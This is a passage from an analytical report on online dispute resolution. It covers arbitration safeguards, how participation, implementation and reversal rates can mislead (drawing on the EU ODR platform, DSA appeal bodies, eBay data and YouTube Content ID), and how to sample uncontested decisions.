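### Which safeguard would have caught which failure

e-Court and the Québec arbitrator failed in different ways. At e-Court, the person who could have corrected the record was absent. In Québec, both sides took part and the decision-maker did not check his own reasons. A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the other.

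| Safeguard | Does the AI Arbitrator have it? | e-Court's absent debtors | Québec's invented authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent must agree after the claim arrives | Yes | Would have caught it | No |
| Parties correct the AI's summaries | Yes | Only for debtors who took part | No |
| AI may use only approved legal sources | Yes, according to the association | No | Probably |
| Arbitrator checks every citation and exhibit | She can, but no rule spells it out | Rarely | Would have caught it |
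| Parties see the authorities before she signs | No | No | Almost certainly |
| Court reviews the finished award | Yes, on narrow grounds | Only after public criticism | Caught it |

Requiring parties to opt in is the strongest protection against repeating e-Court's failure. A debtor who never opens the letter cannot opt in, so her case stays out of the system. The requirement would also have ended e-Court's business model, which depended on people who did not respond. An operator that wants to handle unanswered debt claims therefore cannot just copy the AAA's rules. It would need another way to reach the debtor, such as a phone call or a visit, before software drafts an award against her.

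Correcting the summaries would not have helped the care home in Québec, because the false authorities were in the arbitrator's own analysis, which a summary of the parties' submissions would have left out. The association's technical controls are more relevant. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the tool retrieves text from defined collections of documents before it writes, which makes an invented case much less likely. These controls would do less about the sixth citation, a real decision that did not support the point, because the model can still misstate what a genuine case held.

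A person has to catch that. In the Québec case, looking up the six sources would have taken perhaps an hour. The arbitrator had the power to do it, which is why a rule that merely permits review is a weak safeguard. A better rule would require the arbitrator to confirm, for each citation, that she has opened the source and that it supports the sentence. She could still confirm this without looking, but she would be making a false statement, which is easier to challenge than a lack of care.

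The parties are even better placed to check, because the side about to lose has a strong reason to do so. The care home and ARIHQ found the false citations only after the award was final, and didn't get it annulled until the following April. If the arbitrator had sent both sides his list of authorities a week before signing, their lawyers could have told him that five of the six did not exist.

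## Measuring whether parties accept the outcome

An arbitration award binds the loser whether or not she accepts it, but many other online processes need the parties to take part and then do what the decision requires. Operators therefore like to report that people accept their outcomes, though they mean different things by "acceptance". China's internet courts used it to mean roughly that nobody pursued the case further. It can also mean that the other side agreed to use the process, that the parties settled within it, or that the loser carried out the decision.

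### Four rates from the same 1,000 disputes

Suppose 1,000 buyers complain to an independent consumer body whose rulings do not bind sellers. The body invites each seller to take part, and 500 agree. Buyer and seller settle 200 of those disputes. The body rules on the other 300, for the buyer in 200 and for the seller in 100. Sellers pay in 60 of the 200 cases they lose. Either side can ask for a second ruling, and 30 of the 100 losing buyers do. No sellers do, because they can ignore rulings they dislike.

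| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Respondents who agree to take part ÷ all complaints sent to a respondent | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Settlement | Agreements that both sides confirm ÷ disputes that both sides joined | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% |
| Implementation | Rulings that the loser carries out ÷ rulings that require the loser to do something | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| Uncontested | Rulings that nobody contests ÷ rulings whose loser knew how to contest them | 270 ÷ 300 = 90% |

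The body can truthfully advertise that parties accept 90 per cent of its rulings, even though sellers carry out only 30 per cent of the rulings against them. The 90 per cent includes the rulings against all 140 sellers who refused to pay. At most 260 of the 1,000 buyers who complained got anything.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the definitions. If the body counted the 100 rulings in the seller's favour as "carried out", its implementation rate would rise from 30 per cent to 53, even though those rulings required nothing of the sellers. It should also split the uncontested rate by side, which here gives 70 per cent for buyers and 100 per cent for sellers. It should report the settlement rate both as a share of the disputes that both sides joined, which measures how well the negotiation works, and as a share of all 1,000 complaints, which measures how much it helps the people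 who complain. In Utah's small-claims pilot those two figures were 50 and 18 per cent.

### Traders who never answered

The EU's platform for disputes over online purchases has the longest public record of participation. The platform forwarded each consumer's complaint to the trader, who had 30 days to agree to take the dispute to an approved body. If the trader didn't agree in that time, the platform closed the case automatically.

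Consumers filed 177,127 complaints on the European ODR platform from 2016 to 2022, according to the European Commission's *Application of Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2023). Of these, 3,608 (2 per cent) reached a dispute body, and 1,490 (0.8 per cent of all complaints) ended in an outcome there. According to the Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021), the platform closed 89 per cent of 2020 complaints when the 30-day limit ran out, traders refused 6 per cent, consumers withdrew 4 per cent, and 1 per cent reached a dispute body.

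That last figure seems to count completed cases, because the Commission's later table shows 429 complaints (2.5 per cent) going to a dispute body that year and 163 reaching an outcome. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which closed the platform, appears to make the same mistake in putting the number of cases transferred to dispute bodies at no more than 200 a year. The average number completed was about 200, but at least 318 were transferred in every year up to 2022. The correct numbers would probably not have saved the platform. It stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025, and the law behind it ended on 20 July. That was also the deadline for deleting all case data, so nobody can use the files to study why traders didn't respond.

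The platform looks better if settlements reached elsewhere are counted. In the 2020 survey, 20 per cent of the consumers who replied said that their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or outside it, and another 19 per cent were still talking to the trader. According to the European Parliament's summary of an earlier review, the parties settled up to 42 per cent of disputes directly. A notice from an official EU website may have prompted some traders to answer their customers, but there was no comparison group, and some of those traders would have paid anyway. The Commission tried to bring these conversations onto the platform with a "direct talks" feature, but only about 1 per cent of the talks ended in a settlement recorded there.

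The European Commission mainly blames the growth of large marketplaces, whose own complaint systems left traders with little need for another one. It had redesigned the site, rewritten the notices and tried to keep them out of spam folders, and it concluded that no further changes of this kind would guarantee more replies. Yet when a consumer goes straight to a dispute body, 10 per cent of traders or fewer refuse to take part, on average, in most member states. Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of traders, because some countries make participation compulsory and consumers are more likely to approach a body that the trader already belongs to. Traders may also respond better to a request from a real institution than to an automated notice. A dispute body could test this by having its staff phone a random half of the traders who haven't answered.

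The European Union's new rules will normally give traders 20 working days to tell a dispute body whether they will take part, and the body may treat silence as a refusal. This will make participation easier to measure but may not raise it, since traders still lose nothing by refusing. How much a low participation rate matters also depends on what happens after a refusal. A claimant whose opponent turns down the AI Arbitrator may still get ordinary arbitration, while most consumers on the EU platform received only a notice that their case had closed.

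### Platforms that lose a non-binding ruling

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users appeal a platform's decision about a post or an account to an independent body. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage with the body in good faith, but it does not have to follow the ruling, so a user who wins still depends on the platform to restore the post or account.

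*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports 2025 data from User Rights, the Berlin appeal body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights measures effectiveness partly by how often the platform ends up treating the content in line with the ruling. This rate was 64.9 per cent overall, close to 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. User Rights also measures how often the person who complained gets what they asked for, such as having their post restored or someone else's abusive post removed. That rate was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta.

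Neither measure is quite an implementation rate, because both include "immediate remedies", in which the platform reverses its decision early and User Rights does not have to rule. These made up 35.8 per cent of completed cases overall, but more than half of those at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. The first measure also includes rulings that the platform was right. In the invented example, if settlements are treated as immediate remedies, the 500 disputes that sellers joined would score 72 per cent on the first measure (200 settlements, 60 payments and 100 rulings for the seller) and 52 per cent on the second, but the implementation rate would be 30 per cent.

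If User Rights' two measures use the same denominator, at least six of Meta's 13 points come from cases in which the body agreed with Meta, so Meta had nothing to do. The second measure is therefore more useful to anyone deciding whether to complain, but it appears to exclude inadmissible cases, which were 4,281 of the 8,749 that User Rights received. If the share of TikTok cases that were inadmissible was average, a success rate of 69 per cent means that only about 35 per cent of those who complained about TikTok got what they wanted.

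The overall figure of 64.9 per cent also depends heavily on the mix of platforms. If only TikTok and Meta are counted, TikTok would need to account for about two thirds of the cases to produce that figure. If Meta accounted for two thirds instead, the overall rate would be about 39 per cent, even if neither company changed its behaviour. At Appeals Centre Europe, a larger body in Dublin, Meta's Facebook and Instagram account for 82 per cent of eligible disputes. A regulator should therefore compare appeal bodies platform by platform.

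Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives no overall implementation rate because platforms do not consistently tell the centre what they have done. The report does describe more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil-society groups had reported, mostly as hate speech. The centre sided with the platform in about a third of these cases, leaving about 700 decisions for platforms to carry out. It knows of only a handful that they did carry out. In the other cases, platforms rejected the decision or never replied.

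Appeal bodies also make many rulings with little information. The centre made 72 per cent of its decisions by default, in the user's favour, because the platform had not supplied the content. User Rights made 66 per cent of its rulings on restricted content without the necessary information, and nearly all of those went to the user. A defendant who ignores a small claim in Utah can lose part of her wages, but a platform that ignores an appeal body can also ignore the ruling against it. The platform can argue, with some justification, that nobody has looked at the post. An appeal body should therefore publish separate implementation rates for default decisions and for decisions made after seeing the content.

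The body should also set a date for checking whether platforms have carried out its rulings. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, after a dispute that began in December, so a count in February would have missed it. The body can check without relying on the platform, by opening the link to see whether a post is still there or by asking the user whether her account works again. If some outcomes are still unknown, it should report the implementation rate as a range. For example, if platforms have carried out 60 of 200 rulings, refused 40 and said nothing about 100, the rate is between 30 and 80 per cent.

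### Buying after a dispute

A marketplace can also track whether people return after a dispute. Rule did this at eBay and PayPal because executives wanted to see a profit from dispute resolution and because surveys were unreliable. Some buyers who vowed never to return were back two days later. Unlike the Civil Resolution Tribunal's satisfaction scores, purchase records also cover people who don't answer surveys.

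His team took several hundred thousand buyer accounts that were active in a particular month and separated those that had filed a dispute in that month from those that hadn't. For each account it calculated an activity ratio:

activity ratio = payments in the three months after ÷ payments in the three months before

Buyers who had filed a dispute typically increased their spending more than those who had not, even if they lost. The team had expected winners to buy more afterwards and losers to buy less. Spending afterwards was about 114 per cent of earlier spending for buyers who had filed and 108 per cent for those who had not, so a buyer who had spent $300 in the three months before would typically spend $342 with a dispute and $324 without one. The ratio was highest for buyers who reached an amicable settlement, at about 117 per cent, compared with 114 for those who won a ruling.

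The ratio fell below that of buyers without a dispute only when a dispute lasted more than six weeks, which was the case for under 1 per cent of the accounts. The increase in the ratio was largest after a buyer's first dispute, much smaller for buyers who had filed before, and absent for those who took the problem to their card company instead.

Rule, who by then ran a company that sold dispute systems, concluded that learning how well the process worked made buyers trust the marketplace more. He called the study a "backward-looking A/B test", but it did not assign users to disputes at random, as his own footnote says an A/B test does. People who buy more have more chances to receive a faulty item, so buyers whose spending was already rising would be more likely to file a dispute.

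Filers could have a higher average ratio than non-filers even if disputes had no effect. Suppose there are two kinds of buyer, steady ones with a ratio of 100 per cent and growing ones with a ratio of 140 per cent. If 20 per cent of non-filers are growing buyers, the non-filers' average ratio is 108 per cent. If 35 per cent of filers are, the filers' average is 114 per cent. For the mix to differ this much, growing buyers would have to file disputes a little over twice as often as steady ones, which is quite possible. Rule found the same pattern among light and heavy spenders, but that comparison controls for how much buyers were spending, not for whether their spending was rising. The larger increase after a first dispute is consistent with Rule's explanation, but also with first-time filers being newcomers who were still getting used to the site.

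The comparisons between outcomes have similar problems. Amicable settlements probably involve more helpful sellers and simpler faults. In slow cases, the buyer's money may be tied up for half the period in which the team measured her spending. A buyer who has already lost interest in the site may also prolong the case by answering messages slowly. I still expect long delays to put people off, and the harm is plausible enough to act on, but the study does not measure its size.

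Executives who heard the results joked that eBay should give every new buyer a dispute. Giving disputes to a random selection of new buyers would have been the right experiment. A marketplace can run a similar experiment without creating disputes by sending a random half of its incoming disputes to a faster queue and comparing what the two groups buy over the next three months.

Even a proven increase in buyers' use of eBay would be a limited measure of acceptance. The study followed only buyers, so it doesn't show whether the sellers who paid the refunds accepted the outcome. A buyer who lost unfairly may also keep using eBay only because nobody else sells the parts she needs.

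### Reasons for leaving a decision alone

Operators can calculate the uncontested rate without surveying the parties, which makes it the easiest of the four measures to publish and to misread. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms ruled on 45.3 million internal complaints and upheld their original decision in about 27.6 million. Users took 14,989 disputes to outside appeal bodies, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints they had lost, which gives an uncontested rate of more than 99.9 per cent. This rate does not show that nearly all of those users agreed with the platform, especially as the platforms lost most of the cases that the outside bodies decided.

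Some people don't contest a decision because too little money is at stake. An appeal makes financial sense only if p × V > c, where p is the chance of winning, V is the amount at stake and c is the value of the time and trouble involved. Suppose the lamp buyer has an even chance of recovering her €80, and an appeal would take two hours that she values at €25 each. She would spend €50 worth of time for an expected €40, so she doesn't appeal. With the same odds and effort, she would appeal over an €800 television. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) describes a survey of people who had good reason to complain about a purchase but did nothing. 49 per cent of them thought it would take too long, 42 per cent thought the sum was too small, and 36 per cent doubted that they would get a satisfactory solution. They had not yet received any decision, but the same reasons would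 apply to an appeal.

Others may not know that they can object. Appeals Centre Europe links users' awareness of their rights to how prominently each platform mentions the appeal bodies. Courthouse News reported that Facebook and Instagram produced most of the centre's early cases partly because Meta makes the route easier to find. TikTok told a network of appeal bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but did not reply when the network followed up in December. So TikTok, which has by far the better record of carrying out User Rights' rulings, may also receive fewer challenges because its users don't know where to bring them.

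Dependence on the platform can also discourage people from complaining. A video creator who lives on her YouTube income has a lot to gain from an appeal, but she may worry about annoying the company that controls that income. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same half-year. Many of those complaints may have been baseless, but a creator with a good case cannot be sure how YouTube will see hers.

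A designer can estimate how much of the silence is agreement by testing a different notice. Half of the losing parties, chosen at random, get the usual message, and the other half get one that explains the right to object and has a button for doing so. If 90 per cent of the first group leave the decision uncontested but only 75 per cent of the second do, about 15 in every 100 losing parties stay quiet under the usual notice because they lack a clear and easy way to object. Some of them will object only on the chance of a better result, so staff should also check how many of the extra appeals succeed.

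### Using the rates to decide what to fix

In the invented system, 500 buyers had disputes in which the seller never took part, and 140 won rulings that sellers ignored. More accurate rulings would help neither group. The first problem shows up in the participation rate, and the remedy is to find a better way to reach sellers or to require them to take part. The second shows up in the implementation rate, and a marketplace can solve it by holding the seller's money until the dispute is over. The European Union's directive suggests that compulsory participation also makes traders more willing to carry out decisions, though it gives no figures.

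The settlement rate is useful for testing changes to the negotiation stage, such as a new message template, if the parties confirm their agreements. Withdrawals are a poor substitute for confirmed agreements, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's statistics showed. A marketplace can learn from later purchases what a faster process is worth to it, if it assigns the faster process at random.

The uncontested rate is mainly useful for planning staffing. A body that expects 30 appeals from 300 rulings knows how many reviewers to hire, but it still has to check a sample of the other 270 rulings to find out whether they were right.

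## Reading appeal and reversal rates

Reviewers re-examine only the decisions that people contest, so the reversal rate may not match the error rate for all decisions. Europe's Digital Services Act has produced the largest set of figures for testing whether the two match. A platform that deletes a seller's listing or a user's post isn't really settling a dispute between two parties, but these decisions are still useful evidence for designing a hybrid system because software makes many of them, the people affected can contest all of them, and the largest platforms have to publish the results.

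### From an internal complaint to an outside body

The platform must first tell the user what it has done and why. The user can then complain to the platform for free. The fashion marketplace SHEIN, for example, allows six months, according to its *Digital Services Act* page. The platform reviews its own decision, but the Digital Services Act does not let it rely on software alone. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe or User Rights. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of these bodies, all paid for by the platform, whoever wins. The user can still go to court afterwards. Someone who reported a post that the platform then left online can use the same steps.

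Reviewers mostly check whether the platform followed its own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. Appeals Centre Europe likewise checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's policies, including any exceptions for human rights. A bad rule that the platform applies correctly can therefore survive both reviews, as the rule about delivery scans did.

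### 45.3 million complaints

Maynard combined the official reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025. The services wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1 per cent) of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a reported outcome.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
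| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

These figures are one analyst's totals of the platforms' self-reported data, and the platforms do not all define a complaint in the same way. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of data quality in the new standardised reports, and its title suggests that it found problems. The best source for a single platform's rate is that platform's own report. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to these reports, including many for the first half of 2026.

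Maynard's overall reversal rate of 39.1 per cent is at least plausible. The Commission reports a lower rate, with platforms reversing 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the Act took effect. Google Search could account for the difference. Maynard excluded its 17.8 million complaints because Google did not report their outcomes. Including them would give a combined rate of between 28 per cent, if Google rejected them all, and 56 per cent, if it accepted them all.

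Two equally accurate platforms could report very different reversal rates, so SHEIN's higher rate in the table doesn't necessarily mean its moderation is worse than YouTube's. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 items and are wrong about 500 of them. The first requires paperwork for an appeal, and 400 wronged sellers appeal, along with 30 who broke the rules. The second lets users appeal with one tap, and 400 wronged users appeal, along with 3,600 who broke the rules. Both platforms correct all 400 mistakes that are appealed, so the first reports a reversal rate of 93 per cent (400 of 430) and the second 10 per cent (400 of 4,000).

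A reversal also does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. If software removes a toy because the seller has not supplied a safety certificate, and the seller then uploads one, the platform was right both times. Such reversals may be common on marketplaces, but Maynard's figures do not separate them from corrected errors. In a more extreme case, eBay automatically forgave first strikes, so the reversal rate for those appeals was 100 per cent. An operator should therefore record why it reversed each decision, and at least distinguish its own mistakes from new evidence and goodwill.

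### When the platform does not send the evidence

Platforms lose much more often before the outside bodies. In the same half-year, Maynard counts 7,770 decided disputes, of which 6,641 (85.5 per cent) went against the platform. For the first half of 2025, the Commission reported that these bodies overturned 52 per cent of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms' decisions are unlikely to have become that much worse in six months. The two figures may count cases differently, and default decisions can push the rate up quickly.

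Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe upheld 1,193 platform decisions, overturned 1,714 after review and overturned 7,378 by default, because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. Counting everything, 88 per cent of its decisions went against the platforms:

(1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%

Counting only the cases in which its staff saw the content, the figure is 59 per cent:

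1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

User Rights has a smaller gap. Eder and colleagues report that 84.4 per cent of its concluded proceedings went against the platform, compared with 72.1 per cent of cases with a substantive legal review.

Default decisions also change which kind of moderation looks worst. The centre's rounded totals give approximate rates for each type of dispute:

| What the user disputed | Decisions | Against the platform, all decisions | Against the platform, content seen |
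|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | 5,200 | 98% | 35% |
| Post removed | 1,800 | 84% | 52% |
| Reported post left online | 3,200 | 76% | 63% |

Account suspensions have the highest reversal rate when all decisions are counted, at 98 per cent, but the lowest when only the cases that somebody examined are counted, at 35 per cent. The 35 per cent is a rough figure because the centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 account cases, but the 98 per cent is almost no evidence of whether the suspensions were justified.

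The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension. Some reply that they cannot find it, and others send only the text of the user's profile. YouTube at first withheld content because it considered the centre's privacy safeguards inadequate, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, and the two later signed a data-sharing agreement. When a reported post is still online, the centre's staff can open the link, which helps explain why they reviewed about two thirds of those cases.

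Ruling for the user when a platform supplies no evidence is sensible, since the platform could otherwise win by withholding it. But nobody knows how the 7,378 cases decided this way would have come out if the centre had seen the evidence. If the platforms were right in all of them, the centre would have overturned 17 per cent of decisions instead of 88 per cent. If the unseen cases of each type resembled the seen ones, it would have overturned about 47 per cent. This is lower than the 59 per cent overturned among seen cases because most of the unseen cases were account suspensions, the type in which platforms' decisions were overturned least often. But platforms partly choose which cases to supply evidence for, so their decisions in the unseen cases could be better or worse than those in the seen ones.

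Even a rate based on full review describes only the disputes people chose to bring. About half of the roughly 2,100 disputes over posts left online that the centre reviewed came from the three civil-society groups that had mostly reported hate speech. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist comments posted around a football match, and the centre had agreed with it in all 20 cases reviewed by the time of the report. In its next report, covered in EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre found violations in 86 per cent of the reported scams that platforms had left up. Campaigners look for clear violations, so these rates should be high. They help a platform find content it keeps missing, but they don't measure the share of all reports it gets wrong.

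The bodies also have a reason to want more cases. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the Act's fee structure was meant to reward quality but now rewards quantity, and they call for an empirical study. A regulator could start by comparing what each body earns from a default decision and from a full review.

### The errors that appeals reveal

Some simple algebra shows how much an appeal system can reveal about errors. Let *a* be the share of decisions that somebody appeals, and *r* the share of those that the reviewer rightly reverses. Two kinds of error remain. Let *m* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong but survive the appeal, and *u* the share of unappealed decisions that are wrong. The total error rate is then:

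e = a × r + a × m + (1 − a) × u

An operator normally knows only the first term, a × r. Since the other two terms cannot be negative, a × r is a lower bound on the error rate. When few people appeal, the error rate depends almost entirely on *u*.

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, is a good case for this calculation because it makes so many decisions and so few people dispute them. Record labels and other rights holders supply reference files, and software compares each new video with them. If it finds a match, it automatically claims the video and then blocks it, tracks its audience or gives the rights holder its advertising revenue, depending on what the rights holder chose in advance. Rights holders take the revenue in more than 90 per cent of claims.

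TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54 per cent of automated claims that year, and that over 65 per cent of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. Multiplying these rates shows that disputes revealed errors in about 0.35 per cent of all claims, or 7.7 million. If 1 per cent of the undisputed claims were also wrong, the total error rate would be 1.35 per cent, nearly four times the rate revealed by disputes.

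The 2025 figures are almost the same. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims (0.51 per cent) and won 67.42 per cent of the disputes, so 0.35 per cent of all claims were again visibly wrong. The article gives the uploaders' success rate for 2024 as 70 per cent, higher than the "over 65" in the earlier article, but this would raise the visible error rate for 2024 only to 0.38 per cent.

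| Undisputed claims that are wrong (assumed) | Total error rate, 2025 | Wrong claims, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 11 million |
| 1% | 1.34% | 34 million |
| 5% | 5.32% | 133 million |

YouTube would publish the same dispute figures in all four cases. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube’s Transparency Report*, a commentary on the figures for late 2023, concludes that they do not substantiate concerns about over-blocking, though it accepts that unjustified removals happen. That conclusion is correct, but the figures could hardly have substantiated such concerns, because they include no check of undisputed claims.

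### The claimant reviews the dispute first

The rights holder who made a Content ID claim is the first to review any dispute. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. To maintain the claim after an appeal, the claimant has to file a formal copyright removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The uploader can also contest the removal, and the claimant then has to go to court to keep the video down.

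Hardly any dispute reaches court. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up. Fewer than 1 per cent of these, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

A claimant with an interest in the outcome can make the success rate misleading in either direction. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant does not answer in time. YouTube counts expired claims, like released ones, as resolved for the uploader. A label may let a valid claim expire because the video earns too little to justify a response. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 29 disputed claims, in which rights holders released eight and let 21 expire. If only the released claims were wrong, and if those 29 were typical, the visible error rate in 2025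 would be 0.14 per cent instead of 0.35. Both assumptions are doubtful with such a small sample, but the example shows that a × r is a lower bound on the error rate only when the reversals are correct.

Claimants can also reject valid disputes. Uploaders who appealed against a rejection in 2025 won 75 per cent of the time, though some may also have won because the claimant did not respond. Many other uploaders presumably gave up after the first rejection, and any whose disputes were valid should be counted in the *m* term of the formula.

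### Testing Content ID with known answers

In a preliminary draft, Arnórsson and colleagues looked for errors without relying on disputes. They uploaded thousands of private, blank-screen videos with music whose copyright status they had established beforehand. One set consisted of 790 recordings of classical works that were out of copyright. The recordings had open licences that YouTube's policy excludes from Content ID. None of these videos should have received a claim, but 359 (45.4 per cent) did.

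The software named the correct composition in 93 per cent of the claims on these videos, but every claim was attached to the wrong recording. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to a 2010 recording by somebody else. Rights holders supply the ownership information, and YouTube does not ask them when a copyright expires. Better audio matching alone would therefore not fix the problem, and a reviewer who checked only whether the composition was correct would approve most of these mistaken claims.

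The 45.4 per cent is the chance that Content ID claims a video it should leave alone. The share of claims that are wrong also depends on how common such videos are. In a second set, of 4,000 commercial recordings under copyright, Content ID claimed 55 per cent. If YouTube received only these two kinds of music video, Content ID claimed them at the audit's rates, and one video in 80 were a freely usable classical recording, about 1 per cent of the claimed videos would be wrong. The earlier assumption of 1 per cent is therefore quite reasonable, though the audit doesn't establish the real figure.

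In the second set, Content ID also left 1,814 of the 4,000 protected recordings unclaimed. Some owners may have chosen not to use the system, and others may not have access to it. Content ID claimed about 90 per cent of major labels' recordings and roughly 50 per cent of other labels'. Uploaders have no reason to report a missed claim, so if only they can appeal, the appeal records will include none of these errors. The Digital Services Act is better designed in this respect, because people who report a post can also contest the platform's refusal to act.

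### Comparing human and automated decisions

Rights holders can also search for videos and claim them manually. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13 per cent of these manual claims, about twice the rate for automated ones. YouTube reported a similar gap for the second half of 2023 (0.97 per cent for manual claims against 0.42 per cent for automated ones), and attributes the gap to the years it has spent tuning its software.

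That may be right, but the comparison is unfair to the people, who handle harder cases. Rights holders use the manual tool on videos that the software has missed, for example because the uploader altered the sound or used only a few seconds of a song. An uploader who used a short clip is also more likely to believe that the use was lawful. A marketplace that gives simple refunds to software and the rest to staff will see the same pattern. To compare software and staff fairly, it would have to give both the same random sample of cases and have a third reviewer judge the results without knowing which had decided each case.

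A dispute rate also depends on when disputes are counted. Uploaders can dispute a claim months after it was made, so YouTube counted disputes three months after the half-year ended. An operator that counts on the last day of the period will record a lower appeal rate for its most recent decisions and may mistake that for an improvement.

### Who does not appeal

People choose whether to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals is not a reliable estimate of the error rate across all decisions. It would be a fair estimate, apart from reviewers' mistakes, if those who appealed were a random sample of the people affected.

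Appeals Centre Europe shows how knowing about the option affects the number of disputes. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Some of this growth came from new platforms and types of dispute, but publicity seems to matter too. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs the centre, reports that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024. On 28 May 2026, the day it launched its second report in Dublin, it received 128, its highest daily number from individuals. The launch surely did not cause platforms to make more mistakes, so the increase that day probably came from more people hearing about the centre.

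Many YouTube uploaders have little at stake. Someone whose family video earns no advertising revenue loses nothing from a claim unless the rights holder blocks the video, so even an obviously wrong claim may go undisputed. Professional creators have more to lose, but they depend on YouTube, which the digital-rights group EFF called "the only game in town".

The possible copyright strike is a further deterrent. The earlier condition for a worthwhile appeal, p × V > c, needs another term once losing carries a penalty:

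p × V > c + (1 − p) × S

Here *S* is the cost of the penalty. Suppose a creator has a 75 per cent chance of winning back $40 in advertising revenue, and a strike for a failed appeal would cost her $200 in lost work. Her expected gain is $30 and her expected penalty is $50, so she should drop the appeal even if it takes no time. She would need a chance of just over 83 per cent to break even. A penalty therefore lowers the appeal rate and raises the reversal rate among those who still appeal, without changing the accuracy of the original decisions.

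Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can warn someone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints and then temporarily suspend processing of their complaints. YouTube imposed 1.5 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, almost all of the total across platforms. In the same period, all the platforms together imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content. YouTube suspended about one complainant for every five complaints it decided. Bulk or automated complaints may explain this ratio, and they would also help to explain why YouTube's reversal rate is so low.

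Platforms need some protection against abuse, because large numbers of junk complaints delay everyone with a genuine one. But the platform is judging complaints against itself, and a suspended user's next complaint may be a good one. An operator should have someone outside the complaints team check a sample of these suspensions. It should also publish the number of suspensions alongside the reversal rate, because removing the people who complain most often will change that rate even if the quality of decisions stays the same.

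### Sampling the decisions that nobody contested

To estimate the missing term, *u*, an operator has to review some decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 2,000 undisputed claims at random, gives them to reviewers with no stake in the result, and finds 20 wrong. It would then estimate *u* at 1 per cent, with a plausible range of about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. The operator would learn more about Content ID's overall accuracy from this sample than from all 12.8 million disputes in 2025.

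The operator should draw separate samples from groups that rarely appeal, such as new sellers or people who write in a minority language, since a small group can have a high error rate without changing the average much. It should also sample the appeals it rejected, to estimate *m*, and the cases it decided by default. For copyright claims, the reviewers would need the licence and the date of the composition as well as the video.

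The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation. These rates are useful only if platforms also explain how they identified the errors. If a platform counts a decision as wrong only after a successful complaint, its published error rate is just the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

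## Measuring whether parties find the process fair

An operator that samples its uncontested decisions may find that 99 in 100 are correct and still not know what the parties thought of the process. Their view may affect whether they comply with a decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research suggests that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and many online bodies rely mostly on goodwill to get a losing seller to pay.

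### Voice, neutrality, respect and motives

Researchers usually break procedural fairness into four parts. Voice is the chance to present your side before anyone decides the case. The lamp buyer had little of it if the form gave her nowhere to mention the green door. Neutrality means applying the same rules to both sides. Taobao's sellers questioned it when they complained that buyers filled the juries. Respect means being courteous and taking the complaint seriously enough to explain the result. Trust in motives is the party's belief that the decision-maker was trying to get the answer right and not, for example, to save the marketplace a refund.

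Surveys should measure each part of perceived fairness separately, because the remedies differ. For example, a longer text box gives buyers more room to explain their side, but it won't reassure a buyer who doubts the marketplace's motives.

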